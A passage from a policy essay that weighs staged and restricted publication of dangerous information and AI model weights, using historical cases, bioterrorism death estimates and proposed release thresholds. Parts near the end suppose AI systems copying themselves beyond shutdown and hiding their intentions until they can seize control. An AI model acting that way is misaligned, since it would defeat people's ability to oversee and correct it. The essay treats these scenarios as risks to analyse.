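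The board first proposed giving the full details to researchers with a good reason to see them. The proposal failed partly because no system existed for choosing those researchers and sending them the papers without breaking export or disclosure laws. A developer that publishes a model without its virology knowledge and keeps the complete version for approved users would need a similar system. If the developer sets one up only after a dangerous model is ready, it may face the same choice between publishing everything and shutting out scientists who could use the knowledge for defence.

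Some of the information had also spread before the board met. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September, though without the full methods, and other scientists had seen drafts of the paper.

Nobody is known to have used either paper to cause an outbreak, but this is weak evidence of safety because such an event would be rare. Scientists have since compared new bird flu samples with the published findings, but nobody can say how many lives this has saved. The delay of a few months was too short for anyone to prepare a defence, since the first large supplies of vaccine against a new flu strain take about half a year to produce and supplying the world takes much longer. Scientists and governments used the time mostly to decide on rules.

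The dispute also combined the decision to create the viruses with the decision to publish the papers. By the time anyone argued about publication, the viruses already existed, and withholding the papers would not have reduced the risk of an accident at the laboratories holding them.

### Software flaws and the best delay

When researchers find a flaw in a program, they can tell everyone at once, tell only the program's maker, or tell the maker first and publish later. Publication warns users and pressures the maker, but it also helps attackers. Commey compares his defender-first window to a model of this choice by Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu, who work out how long to delay publication.

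In their model, someone acting for the public sets a deadline for publishing the flaw, and the company then decides when to release a repair, or patch. A faster patch costs the company more, and its customers suffer most of the damage from attacks, so without the pressure of a deadline the company takes longer than would be best for everyone.

Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. Suppose the company spends 100/*t* to produce a patch in *t* weeks. While the flaw is secret, attackers who discover it independently do damage of 1 per week. Once it is public, the damage rises to 4 per week. The company bears a quarter of the damage through lost customers, and everyone installs the patch as soon as it appears.

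Suppose the company takes *t* weeks to patch the flaw, the patch costs 100/*t*, and each week of delay costs the company *w*. Its total cost, 100/*t* + *wt*, is lowest when it takes √(100/*w*) weeks. While the flaw is secret, *w* is 0.25 and the company takes 20 weeks. Making the flaw public raises *w* to 1 and shortens the time to 10 weeks. The total cost to society, counting the patch and all the damage, depends on the deadline.

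| When the flaw becomes public | Patch appears after | Cost of patch | Damage from attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 weeks | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| After 5 weeks | 10 weeks | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| After 10 weeks | 10 weeks | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| After 15 weeks | 15 weeks | 6.7 | 15 | 21.7 |
| Not until the patch appears | 20 weeks | 5 | 20 | 25 |

In this example the ten-week deadline is the best policy and immediate publication is the worst. With immediate publication the company works just as fast, but attackers have ten weeks to exploit a public flaw. Without a deadline the flaw stays secret, but the company takes twice as long to repair it. Immediate publication would do better if more attackers already knew about the flaw, because publication would then help them less.

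The case for publishing a flaw depends on someone being able to produce a patch. If nobody could, publication would raise the damage from 1 to 4 per week indefinitely, and a deadline would pressure no one. Arora and colleagues allow for users who protect themselves in other ways, such as by switching off the faulty feature. But nobody can switch off a feature of the human body that a virus exploits, and a vaccine takes longer to make and distribute than most patches.

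Security researchers follow a version of this policy. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives a company 90 days to produce a patch. If the company misses the deadline, the team publishes the flaw anyway. The deadline also prevents companies from abusing the delay to keep an embarrassing flaw secret indefinitely.

Governments have sometimes kept software flaws secret for their own use. The US National Security Agency knew of a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows and used it for spying. A group of hackers obtained the agency's tools and published them in April 2017, a month after Microsoft issued a patch. In May, other attackers used the tools to spread a program called WannaCry, which infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals.

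If the agency had told Microsoft years earlier, most of those computers might have had the patch long before anyone attacked them. Outsiders cannot judge whether the secret was worth keeping, because they do not know what the agency learned from its spying. The case does show that a secret can be stolen after a delay that gave defenders nothing. It also shows the limits of openness, since many victims had two months to install the patch and did not.

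Software is the clearest case in which publishing information on a schedule helps defenders. Publishing a model differs from publishing a flaw because people can keep using the model to find new flaws after the known ones are permanently patched. If defenders fix everything they find with a model before its release, users are protected only from the flaws the defenders thought to look for.

### Staged and restricted AI releases

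In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, and published only a small version. The company worried that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Commey calls this staged release the canonical example of using time as a policy instrument.

Two students at Brown University published their own copy of the full model in August, after estimating that training it would cost about $50,000. The restriction therefore kept an equivalent model from the public for about six months. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence that the versions already available had been misused.

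The delay can be defended, although critics had called it a publicity stunt and GPT-2 now looks harmless beside later models. OpenAI did not know in February how people would use the model, and the delay did little harm because the company published smaller versions in the meantime. If actions are judged by their foreseeable consequences, such a precaution can be right even when the danger never appears. OpenAI could learn from each stage because misuse of GPT-2 would have been common and minor, but a developer could not learn this way about a model that might enable a single catastrophe.

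Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders in April 2026 so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 about five months later. The defenders' head start ended then if GLM-5.3 is as capable as some testers think, and lasted longer if it is weaker.

Defenders could do far more to prepare for Mythos Preview than for GPT-2, because software companies could repair each flaw the model found, while nobody could have protected the public from fluent fake news in 2019 in a similar way. Defenders found more than 10,000 flaws, but how many attacks the delay prevented depends on how many of those flaws companies repaired, how many users installed the repairs, and how many of the same flaws attackers would have exploited.

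The US government restricted Anthropic's models more forcefully in June 2026. According to an October analysis by Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models, which it restored on 1 July. In an executive order that month, the government had set up a voluntary framework for getting early access to new models and had said it did not intend to license them. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice.

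The withdrawal lasted 19 days and was possible only because the models were closed. It also cut off customers who relied on the two models, and the government could have ordered it just as easily for a bad reason. The lack of a disaster in those 19 days does not show that the order was necessary. It may still have been useful even though the models were later restored, because officials may have received reassurance or changes that they would not have got otherwise.

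### Defence, substitutes and abuse compared

| Case | Could a defence arrive in time? | Substitutes | Later abuse or doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb article, 1979 | No, but controls on nuclear material already slowed new programmes | Scattered facts, the Los Alamos report and a rival account | The government dropped the case; officials later gained wider powers |
| Water-supply disc, 2001 | Possibly, if water suppliers improved their security | Unclear; few federal datasets were both useful and unique | An agency used the same procedure on legal publications in 2004 |
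| Bird flu papers, 2011–12 | Not during a delay of months | A conference talk and circulating drafts, both incomplete | The board reversed its advice |
| Software flaws | Often, if companies issue patches and users install them | Attackers can find the same flaw or steal it | Companies can use secrecy to put off repairs |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Hardly | A full copy within six months | The feared misuse did not appear during the delay |
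| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Partly | GLM-5.3, about five months later | Too early to judge |
| Commerce Department order, 2026 | Unlikely in 19 days | Rival companies' models | The government relented; a licensing system may remain |

In most of these cases, similar information was available from other sources, but it was often incomplete or arrived late. Checking whether information is already available keeps judges and officials from banning what any determined person can find, but if they check nothing else, they will underestimate what a clear and complete version adds.

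The table better supports the claim that restricters make mistakes than the claim that they act in bad faith. The declassification reviewers at Los Alamos carelessly released too much, and the officials who destroyed the water disc chose a needlessly permanent remedy. Only the 2004 order looks much like an attempt to hide ordinary government business, and librarians defeated it quickly because they knew about it. Outsiders have less chance to object when a company privately decides to withhold a model, or when a government confidentially asks it to.

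None of the publications led to a known catastrophe, but these cases are famous, so they aren't a random sample. People remember a restriction when somebody fights it, and restrictions with weak justifications are more likely to be fought. Suppose officials impose 1,000 restrictions, of which 100 are needless. If 20% of the needless ones become famous but only 1% of the others do, the famous cases will include 20 needless restrictions and 9 justified ones. About 69% of the famous cases will be mistakes, although the officials were wrong only 10% of the time.

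Selection can also work the other way, because successful censorship may leave no trace, and the people who would have benefited from the information never learn what they lost. In 1950 *Scientific American* gave in to a government request, changed an article by Hans Bethe on the hydrogen bomb and burned 3,000 printed copies. Historians know about that case, but they have much less evidence to find when an editor quietly drops an article before printing.

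A better test would start from a complete list of decisions and follow up each one. The Government Printing Office's figures on recalls come closest to this. Between late 1994 and January 2002, it distributed 230,019 titles to libraries and recalled 20, or about one in 11,500, most commonly because they contained errors or were out of date. The figures suggest that officials seldom recalled titles, but they exclude every document that an agency decided not to send to libraries.

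## Estimates of lives lost and saved

Past disputes show how particular publications turned out, but not how many deaths to expect from a model with a small chance of enabling a catastrophe. Users of Commey's equations must supply that number themselves. Several researchers have tried to estimate it for biological weapons, and one compared the expected deaths with the lives that open release might save.

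### Greenblatt's estimate

In June 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that publishing the weights of models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological and similar weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. Anthropic had recently said it could not rule out that its Claude Opus 4 model had this capability.

He compared open release with a world in which nobody publishes such weights and closed models have good safeguards. If attackers can easily bypass the safeguards on closed models, open release adds fewer deaths than he estimated.

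Nearly all of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic. Greenblatt put the toll of COVID-19 at about 30 million and thought open release would raise the chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. An increase of 0.1% would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. To reach his total of 100,000, the yearly chance would have to rise by about 0.33 percentage points, or the average pandemic would have to kill about 100 million people. Greenblatt gives reasons to expect a higher toll, since some pandemics are much worse than COVID-19 and one famous attack might inspire others. He doesn't say how much these possibilities add, so his total is a judgement rather than a calculation from his stated figures.

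He valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the yearly cost at $100 billion to $1 trillion, or very roughly 0.1% to 1% of the world's economic output. He doubted that publishing the weights would bring ordinary benefits this large, because people could use the same models while the weights stayed private. He would have judged release harmful on those grounds alone.

Even so, he concluded that release would probably do more good than harm, because it might reduce the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people and perhaps kill most of them. He did not campaign for release, which he described as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain.

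### Forecasts of epidemics

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events. The researchers asked how likely people are to cause an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 in 2028.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the chance at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus.

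The experts thought that protective measures would remove most of this increase. In the influenza scenario, their estimate of the risk fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if leading models were closed and resisted attempts to evade their safeguards, and if companies that make synthetic DNA screened their customers and orders. The 0.4% forecast assumes both measures, so it doesn't show how much closing the weights would achieve alone. If screening accounted for most of the reduction, governments could save most of the same lives without restricting models.

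*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) calculated the risk from individuals and groups of up to five people acting without the backing of a state or terrorist organisation. Righetti estimated how many people could make a dangerous virus without being stopped, what share of them would try in a given year, how often the virus would spread widely, and how many people it would then kill.

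He estimated that about 89,000 people could make such a virus. He then supposed that AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates who could do so by ten percentage points and helped attackers plan. The number of capable people would then rise to about 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%. His estimate of deaths would rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000, or to 52,000 if AI or other tools also helped attackers find a more dangerous virus. In the trial with 153 novices, the models of mid-2025 did not clearly increase laboratory success, so his estimates are forecasts about more capable systems.

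Righetti's published totals are lower than his central figures imply. A 1.05% chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people comes to about 26,000 deaths a year, but he reports 14,000. In his worst scenario, a 1.3% chance of 10 million deaths comes to 130,000, but he reports 52,000. The published totals appear to be medians from his computer simulations, while a utilitarian needs the mean. The two can differ greatly. If there is a 90% chance that the true figure is 1,000 deaths and a 10% chance that it is a million, the median is 1,000 and the mean is 100,900.

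### Why the totals differ

The survey gives the chance of an epidemic above a certain size, but not the average death toll of such an epidemic, so the table uses three possible death tolls to convert each estimated increase in risk into expected deaths a year. The lowest is the survey's threshold, the middle is Righetti's central figure, and the highest is Greenblatt's figure for COVID-19.

| Source of the increase | Rise in yearly chance | 100,000 deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million | 30 million |
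|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt: open release, using 0.1% | 0.1 points | 100 | 2,500 | 30,000 |
| Survey: AI matches the top virologists on a test | 1.2 points | 1,200 | 30,000 | 360,000 |
| Survey: AI helps half of non-experts, without the two protective measures rather than with them | 0.85 points | 850 | 21,250 | 255,000 |
| Righetti: AI helps with laboratory work and planning | 0.9 points | 900 | 22,500 | 270,000 |

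Each total depends more on the assumed death toll, which changes it 300-fold, than on the assumed probability, which changes it at most 12-fold. Greenblatt gets a high total from a small increase in the chance of a very deadly pandemic. The survey's increase of 1.2 percentage points would give his estimate of 100,000 deaths if the average epidemic killed about 8.3 million people.

The probabilities also describe different events. The experts forecast any epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, which is much more likely than another COVID-19. Their 1.2 points also cover help from all AI models, including closed ones, whereas Greenblatt estimated what open release would add. His figures are therefore easier to reconcile with theirs than they seem. Righetti's similar probabilities provide little independent support, because he co-authored the survey and used its results to choose some of his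 own figures.

The dollar figures are a poor basis for comparison because they value each death differently. Righetti gets about $100 billion from 12,000 extra deaths at roughly $8.75 million each. Greenblatt's lower figure is also $100 billion, but it comes from 100,000 deaths at $1 million each.

The least certain part of Righetti's calculation is how many people would want to start an epidemic. He estimated about 0.01 per million science graduates a year from past cases of people who sought such weapons, and 0.1 per million from plots against American presidents. The effects of motive and ability also multiply, and a laboratory trial can measure only ability. In his simulations, raising graduates' laboratory success rate to 10% left deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising the share who would try to one in a million left them below 33,000. Both changes together pushed deaths above 100,000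 a year.

### How accurate the forecasters have been

Some of the forecasters' related predictions have already proved wrong, though nobody can yet check a forecast about epidemics in 2028. Most participants in the 2025 survey did not expect AI to match the best virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and the nonprofit SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

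Forecasters expected too little of AI on a written test but too much of it in laboratory work. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the novice trial. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Virologists expected 40% and superforecasters 16%. Since forecasters have erred in both directions, moving all their epidemic forecasts in one direction would not correct them.

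The same 77 people gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. By then o3 had already matched the top virologists, which the experts in the earlier survey had said would raise the risk to 1.5%. The two groups included different people and the definitions differed slightly, but the earlier experts may also have taken a high test score as a sign of much broader abilities, which did not come with it. That is a reason not to read the 1.5% as an estimate of the current risk.

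Of the 65 people who took a second survey after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also said they would raise their forecast to 0.7% if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. Such surveys are most useful for showing which evidence would change specialists' minds and by how much.

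The forecasts are much less useful for estimating the level of risk. In the first round, the middle half of them ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Observing whether epidemics occur will settle the disagreement only slowly. If someone thinks yearly chances of 0.3% and 1.5% are equally likely, 20 years without an epidemic should raise their probability for the lower figure from 50% to only 56%.

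*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review from December 2024, described existing studies as nascent and often speculative. Experiments since then have improved the evidence on what novices can do, but researchers still rely mostly on judgement to estimate who would attack and how far an engineered virus would spread.

### The record of bioterrorism

Past attacks provide some evidence about motive and competence, and they have killed very few people. *From pandemics to preparedness* counts 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019. Righetti puts the total deaths in those years at nine, including five from the anthrax letters mailed in the United States in 2001.

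In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), Scott Alexander notes that the median attack by a non-state group kills no one. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly. An early AI-assisted attack might kill two people instead of one, and governments would respond before anyone carried out a far deadlier attack. This is part of his case for waiting before restricting open models.

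Alexander himself gives the strongest counterargument, which is that attacks are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that nobody may attempt one between the time AI makes them slightly more dangerous and the time it makes them far more dangerous. At the past rate of about one attack every 18 months, a given year has a 52% chance of passing without one. If AI went from doubling the danger to multiplying it a thousandfold within a year, the chance of getting the warning he relies on would be only about 50%. He replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly.

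The median is also the wrong figure for calculating expected deaths. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, point out that most deaths from terrorism and war come from a few enormous events. They model the chance that an attack kills more than *x* people as 1/√*x*. The median attack then kills four people, while the average is about 180,000 if deaths are capped at the world population of eight billion. Attacks that kill more than a million people account for over 99% of that average.

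But the curve fits the record of biological attacks poorly. It implies that about a third of attacks kill ten people or more, and none of the 33 did. Millett and Snyder-Beattie took the slope from earlier research that combined chemical and biological terrorism, and they call their extrapolation naive. The record doesn't support the figure of 180,000, but 33 attacks are too few to rule out a disaster that happens once in a thousand attacks.

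The failures may also be weak evidence about attackers who have better advice. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which according to Millett and Snyder-Beattie wanted biological weapons to cause human extinction, released anthrax in Tokyo in 1993. *Anthrax revisited* explains that the attack failed because the cult used a weakened strain that vets use as an animal vaccine. A competent adviser would have noticed the problem. The record is still reassuring if past attackers failed because few people want to kill indiscriminately and most of those are disorganised, but it is a poor guide if they failed for lack of knowledge that a model could supply.

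### Lives that AI might save

Estimates of the benefits are scarcer and mostly concern AI in general. In mid-2026 a panel of experts forecast deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The median forecast for 2050 was 1.65 million deaths if AI progresses slowly and 500,000 if it progresses rapidly.

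Open-weight models would have to account for about 9% of that difference to save 100,000 lives a year. They might, if clinics in poor countries can afford to run them but can't afford closed models. But many of the forecasters doubted that treatments discovered by AI would be decisive in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep these death rates high. These lives would also be saved decades after the first deaths from an attack, and by then people might have better defences against engineered viruses.

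The same panel's forecasts allow a rough check on Greenblatt's doubts about economic benefits. The experts expected American chatbot users to want about $450 on average to give up AI for a month in 2026, or $5,400 for a year. If 150 million Americans use chatbots, that comes to $810 billion a year. Open release would have to provide about an eighth of this value to be worth $100 billion a year. That share seems high for the United States, where most users could switch to a closed model. But the calculation leaves out the rest of the world and the businesses that adapt open models to their own work.

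### How takeover risk reverses the result

Greenblatt's conclusion depends on a different kind of benefit, a possible reduction in the risk of AI takeover. He thought there was roughly a 30% chance of a takeover. Outside researchers who can inspect and retrain capable models might learn how to prevent one, and wider access might make the public and governments take the danger more seriously.

A small reduction in the risk of human extinction would offset the deaths he predicted. With eight billion people alive, reducing that risk by 0.00125 percentage points, or 1 in 80,000, saves 100,000 lives in expectation, which offsets one year of those deaths. Offsetting ten years would require a reduction of 0.0125 percentage points.

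How plausible this is depends on the size of the risk. Greenblatt thought that AI takeover and other causes would kill perhaps 20% of humanity in expectation, or 1.6 billion people. Open release would then have to prevent only one in 16,000 of those deaths to offset a year of attacks. If the whole risk of extinction from AI is 1 in 10,000, open release would have to remove an eighth of it.

Experts' forecasts fall between these two. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress by 2030 is rapid, and a 2% chance if it is slow. Those forecasts imply at least 80 million expected deaths if progress is rapid and at least 16 million if it is slow. To offset a year of attacks, open release would have to prevent one in 800 of those deaths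 in the rapid case, or one in 160 in the slow case.

No experiment could show whether publishing a particular model had changed the probability of takeover by 1 in 80,000, since takeover would happen at most once. Specialists disagree even about the rough size of such risks. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports surveys taken before and after a forecasting tournament. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens at 0.01%, and biorisk experts put it at 1%. That gap is about 800 times the change that would reverse Greenblatt's result. Between the two surveys, the superforecasters' estimate fell about tenfold and the experts' rose slightly.

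Open release could also increase the risk of takeover. Greenblatt acknowledged that it might help researchers outside the big companies build more powerful systems, and thought this was probably harmful. An increase in takeover risk of 0.00125 points would double the expected deaths instead of cancelling them.

He also said that the benefits of open weights would be much smaller if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. This seriously weakens the case for release, because a utilitarian has to compare publishing a model with the best alternative. A company could let a few hundred vetted researchers study the full model without publishing it. This would do less for public awareness, but it might secure most of the research benefit while causing a small fraction of the deaths.

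### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

One objection to this reasoning is that it is fanatical, which is philosophers' term for theories on which any chance, however small, of a large enough gain outweighs a certain, moderate good. Lewis's Inquisitor reasons this way about damnation. The objection is that if small changes in the risk of extinction can justify 100,000 deaths a year, they can justify almost anything.

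The problem gets worse if people who don't yet exist count too. Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue that reducing the risk of extinction has a very high expected value because it protects all future generations. If 800 billion people could live in total, reducing that risk by 1 in 8 million would offset 100,000 deaths. But an engineered pandemic might also end humanity. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume, somewhat arbitrarily, that 1 in 10,000 pandemics from dangerous flu research would do so. If the same share applied to attacks, and open release raised the yearly chance of a pandemic by 0.33 percentage points, open release would add a 1 in 3 million chance of extinction, or about 267,000 further expected deaths. Offsetting all of these deaths would require reducing the risk of extinction by about 1 in 2.2 million.

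A utilitarian could avoid fanaticism by ignoring probabilities below some cut-off, but the ignored risks can add up. If a million people each ignore a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. A probability of 1 in 80,000 is also not absurdly small, since people fasten their seat belts against a much smaller chance of dying on a single trip. The estimated deaths from bioterrorism also depend on a low probability, about 1 in 300 a year, and a cut-off between these two probabilities would look as if it had been chosen to get the preferred answer.

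Ignoring a probability because it is uncertain would also be a mistake. Millett and Snyder-Beattie observe that when a catastrophe seems extremely unlikely, accounting for doubts about the estimate usually raises the estimated risk. Suppose someone's best estimate is 1 in 1 million, but there is a 1% chance that the true figure is 1 in 1,000. The overall probability is then about 1 in 91,000, eleven times the best estimate.

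A stronger objection is that nobody knows whether open release makes takeover more or less likely, a problem philosophers call cluelessness. Suppose that release will either lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points or raise it by as much. Someone who gives the good outcome a 51% chance should expect release to save 160,000 lives, more than enough to offset a year of attacks, while someone who gives it a 49% chance should expect 160,000 deaths on top of those from attacks. Few people could say which of these probabilities is closer to their own view, and there is no available evidence they could use to decide.

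Assuming that unknown effects cancel out is reasonable when there is no reason to expect one effect rather than its opposite, as with the chance that a rescued stranger will turn out to be a tyrant. The assumption is not justified here, because there are specific reasons to expect both benefits, such as safety research and public awareness, and harms, such as faster development of dangerous systems, and nobody knows how to weigh them. The estimate of 100,000 deaths is also uncertain, but better evidence could narrow it, since researchers can repeat laboratory trials and test whether DNA companies catch suspicious orders.

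Some measures are worthwhile whether open weights raise or lower the risk of AI takeover. Greenblatt supported better screening of DNA orders and wanted companies that publish capable models to remove virology from the training data. Both measures would reduce deaths from attacks while still allowing most safety research.

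## Proposed rules for when to restrict release

Better screening of DNA orders would save lives whatever developers publish, but they would still have to decide which models to publish. That question became a public dispute in July 2026. Tech Policy Press reported that some Trump administration officials had suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, in retaliation for the alleged distillation of American ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare. Technology companies responded with an open letter, to which Dario Amodei replied.

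People disagree mostly about how dangerous an open-weight model has to be to justify restricting its release, and about who has to produce the evidence. Few want to ban every such model or to publish every one.

### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

Microsoft and 24 other companies and organisations, the first to sign the letter of 24 July, accept that nobody can control weights after release. But they argue that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. If everyone depends on a few closed models, a breach or fault at one company affects many people at once.

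The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". They don't say when a restriction would stop being premature. Waiting for demonstrated harm is a reasonable rule for fraud and routine hacking, because the first few cases do little harm. With an engineered epidemic, the first case could be catastrophic. If the signatories would accept a laboratory experiment as a demonstration, their rule is much closer to Amodei's than it looks.

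The signatories also compare open models with open-source software, which many people inspect and repair. The comparison works for flaws that users want fixed but not for safeguards, because an attacker who has a model without them has no reason to install a safer version. The signatories' example of defence is cybersecurity, and they do not mention biology.

In his reply of 27 July, published by Anthropic, Amodei agrees that open weights widen access and give customers more control. He opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese models, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be among the people he fears. His greatest worry is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models, which it could do in secret. He therefore wants to keep advanced chips out of China and stop large-scale distillation.

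To address misuse, Amodei proposes mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models would be exempt. This rule relies on testers recognising a dangerous model in time. Amodei also wants tests, not assumptions, to settle whether access helps attackers more than defenders, as he fears it will in biology.

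He does not say what should happen when an open model fails. He calls open-weight models "a public good" only if they lack dangerous capabilities, which suggests that developers should not publish models that have them. Scott Alexander pointed out in Astral Codex Ten that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Someone who opposes banning open weights as a category could therefore support a rule that blocks every leading open model.

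Both sides have commercial interests in chips as well as models. Nvidia, whose chief executive led the letter, sells chips to people who run open models, and Amodei wants to limit the sale of such chips to China. But Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that Google and OpenAI also signed, although they depend on closed models as much as Anthropic does. They gave up little by signing, because the letter does not commit anyone to publish a model.

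The article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but argues that their developers, like those of closed models, should have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. Developers of open models have to do nearly all of this before release.

### Who has to prove what

Ben Brooks, a Harvard fellow who used to lead public policy for the AI company Stability AI, would make openness the default even for the most capable models. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), he argues that governments should restrict a model only if it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce, and only if the evidence meets a minimum standard of confidence. He would accept requiring developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with a government institute and record their reasons for publishing.

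Brooks relies on two factual claims. The first is that other people, such as companies that sell synthetic DNA or patch software, can stop much of the harm. The second is that the best models of August 2025 gave attackers only negligible advantages. The trial with 153 novices gave the second claim some support for laboratory work, but it is much harder to defend for hacking now that GLM-5.3 has turned public Firefox patches into working attacks.

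Özcan and colleagues, by contrast, would keep an advanced model closed by default and open it only when there is credible evidence that someone can effectively mitigate its risks.

The two defaults give different answers whenever the evidence is inconclusive, which is often. Suppose tests leave it equally likely that publishing a model adds a 1 in 500 chance of a catastrophic attack or that it adds none. Brooks would probably allow publication, since nobody can show that the model is dangerous, but Özcan and colleagues would not allow it, since nobody can show that it is safe. A utilitarian would average the two possibilities and get 1 in 1,000. That exceeds the 1 in 1,460 threshold from the earlier invented example, so the developer should withhold the model. If the worse possibility were 1 in 1,000, the average would be 1 in 2,000 and the developer should publish.

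Brooks describes risk as the product of probability, consequences and confidence in those estimates. But an expected-value calculation already accounts for doubt about the probability, so reducing the result because the evidence is weak would count that doubt twice.

His better argument for a high standard of evidence is that officials allowed to act on weak evidence will restrict too much. However, developers cannot take back a model once they release it, but they can release a withheld one later. That is a reason to wait in close cases, provided somebody is collecting the evidence.

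### Greenblatt's three thresholds

Ryan Greenblatt thought that publishing models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would probably do more good than harm, but he named three more advanced abilities that would probably change his mind.

One proposed rule is to restrict release of models that can significantly speed up AI research. Greenblatt suggested a threshold of about 1.5 times the normal rate of progress in methods, at which researchers would make a year's progress in eight months. Publishing such a model would help many more people build powerful AI systems, and could increase the takeover risk that release was supposed to reduce.

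Another is the ability to replicate and adapt without human help. If a model could copy itself to new computers and get the resources to keep running, people might not be able to shut down every copy.

The third threshold is the ability to speed up research on biological weapons. Greenblatt distinguished this from helping amateurs make known weapons, because new ones could be far deadlier. He was less certain about this threshold than about the one for AI research.

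All three follow from his view that most of the expected deaths from AI will come from systems much more powerful than today's. He said he might accept highly capable open models if researchers had basically solved how to keep AI systems under control, though that would also depend on the danger from biological weapons. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is very unlikely has little reason to accept the deaths from amateur attacks, and would restrict release earlier.

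The threshold for AI research is precise but hard to apply. To learn whether a model speeds up progress by a factor of 1.5, a developer has to estimate how fast its researchers would have worked without the model. The developer also has to allow for what others could get the model to do after months of further training.

Greenblatt doubted that anyone needed to campaign for these limits, since he expected large companies and governments to lose interest in publishing such models. He also rejected opposing earlier releases just to set a precedent. But a system for making these decisions takes time to build, as the bird flu dispute showed. If open models trail closed ones by a few months, a government that starts recruiting testers only when a closed model crosses a threshold may not be ready when an open model does.

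Although he thought a release would probably be beneficial, he believed a company would be acting aggressively if it decided alone to publish a model with a reasonable chance of helping amateurs make weapons. He would rather leave the decision to an impartial body, such as a well-informed and representative citizens' assembly.

### Waiting for a first disaster

Alexander would wait for a small disaster, which he calls the "first foreshock", before restricting open weights. He expects early AI-assisted attacks to be small enough to serve as a warning. He also thinks people resent any burden of preparing for a disaster but demand action as soon as one begins, and he cites the attacks of 11 September 2001, COVID-19 and the Hugging Face break-in.

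Alexander would therefore press for restrictions in advance only against dangers that would be too late to stop once they appeared. He includes AI takeover, because a clever system would hide its intentions until it was ready to win, but not criminal hacking, because governments would act long before hackers destroyed the internet. He also believes the supporters of open weights are too strong to beat before anything has gone wrong, so safety campaigners would waste their influence by trying.

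Much of this is advice to campaigners. A developer with good evidence that its own model is dangerous can withhold it without winning a political argument or waiting for someone to die.

Waiting for a disaster before restricting release is risky because the first one may be large. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the first serious attack kills ten people and leads to a ban, and a 1% chance that it starts an epidemic that kills 2.5 million. The expected death toll is then about 25,000, nearly all of it from the epidemic. Alexander thinks hacking alone would be enough to get people's attention.

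A ban after the attack would also leave every earlier model in circulation. If attackers used a model published in January and the government acted in June, it could stop only later releases. The attack is a useful warning if the models already public are much less dangerous than the next ones, but not if those models could cause the disaster.

People also have to know what caused the harm, which is hard when attackers run open-weight models privately. The wave of hacking in "Black October" 2026 partly tested Alexander's prediction, and the United States had not banned open weights by early December. Perhaps the damage was too small, or nobody could say how much of it open models had caused.

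Alexander predicts that after an AI-assisted attack with only two deaths, the government would "go into panic mode and ban everything". Such a ban would remove harmless models along with dangerous ones. If he is right, supporters of open weights also have a reason not to wait, because a narrow rule adopted before an attack might protect more open models than no rule at all.

### Tiered release

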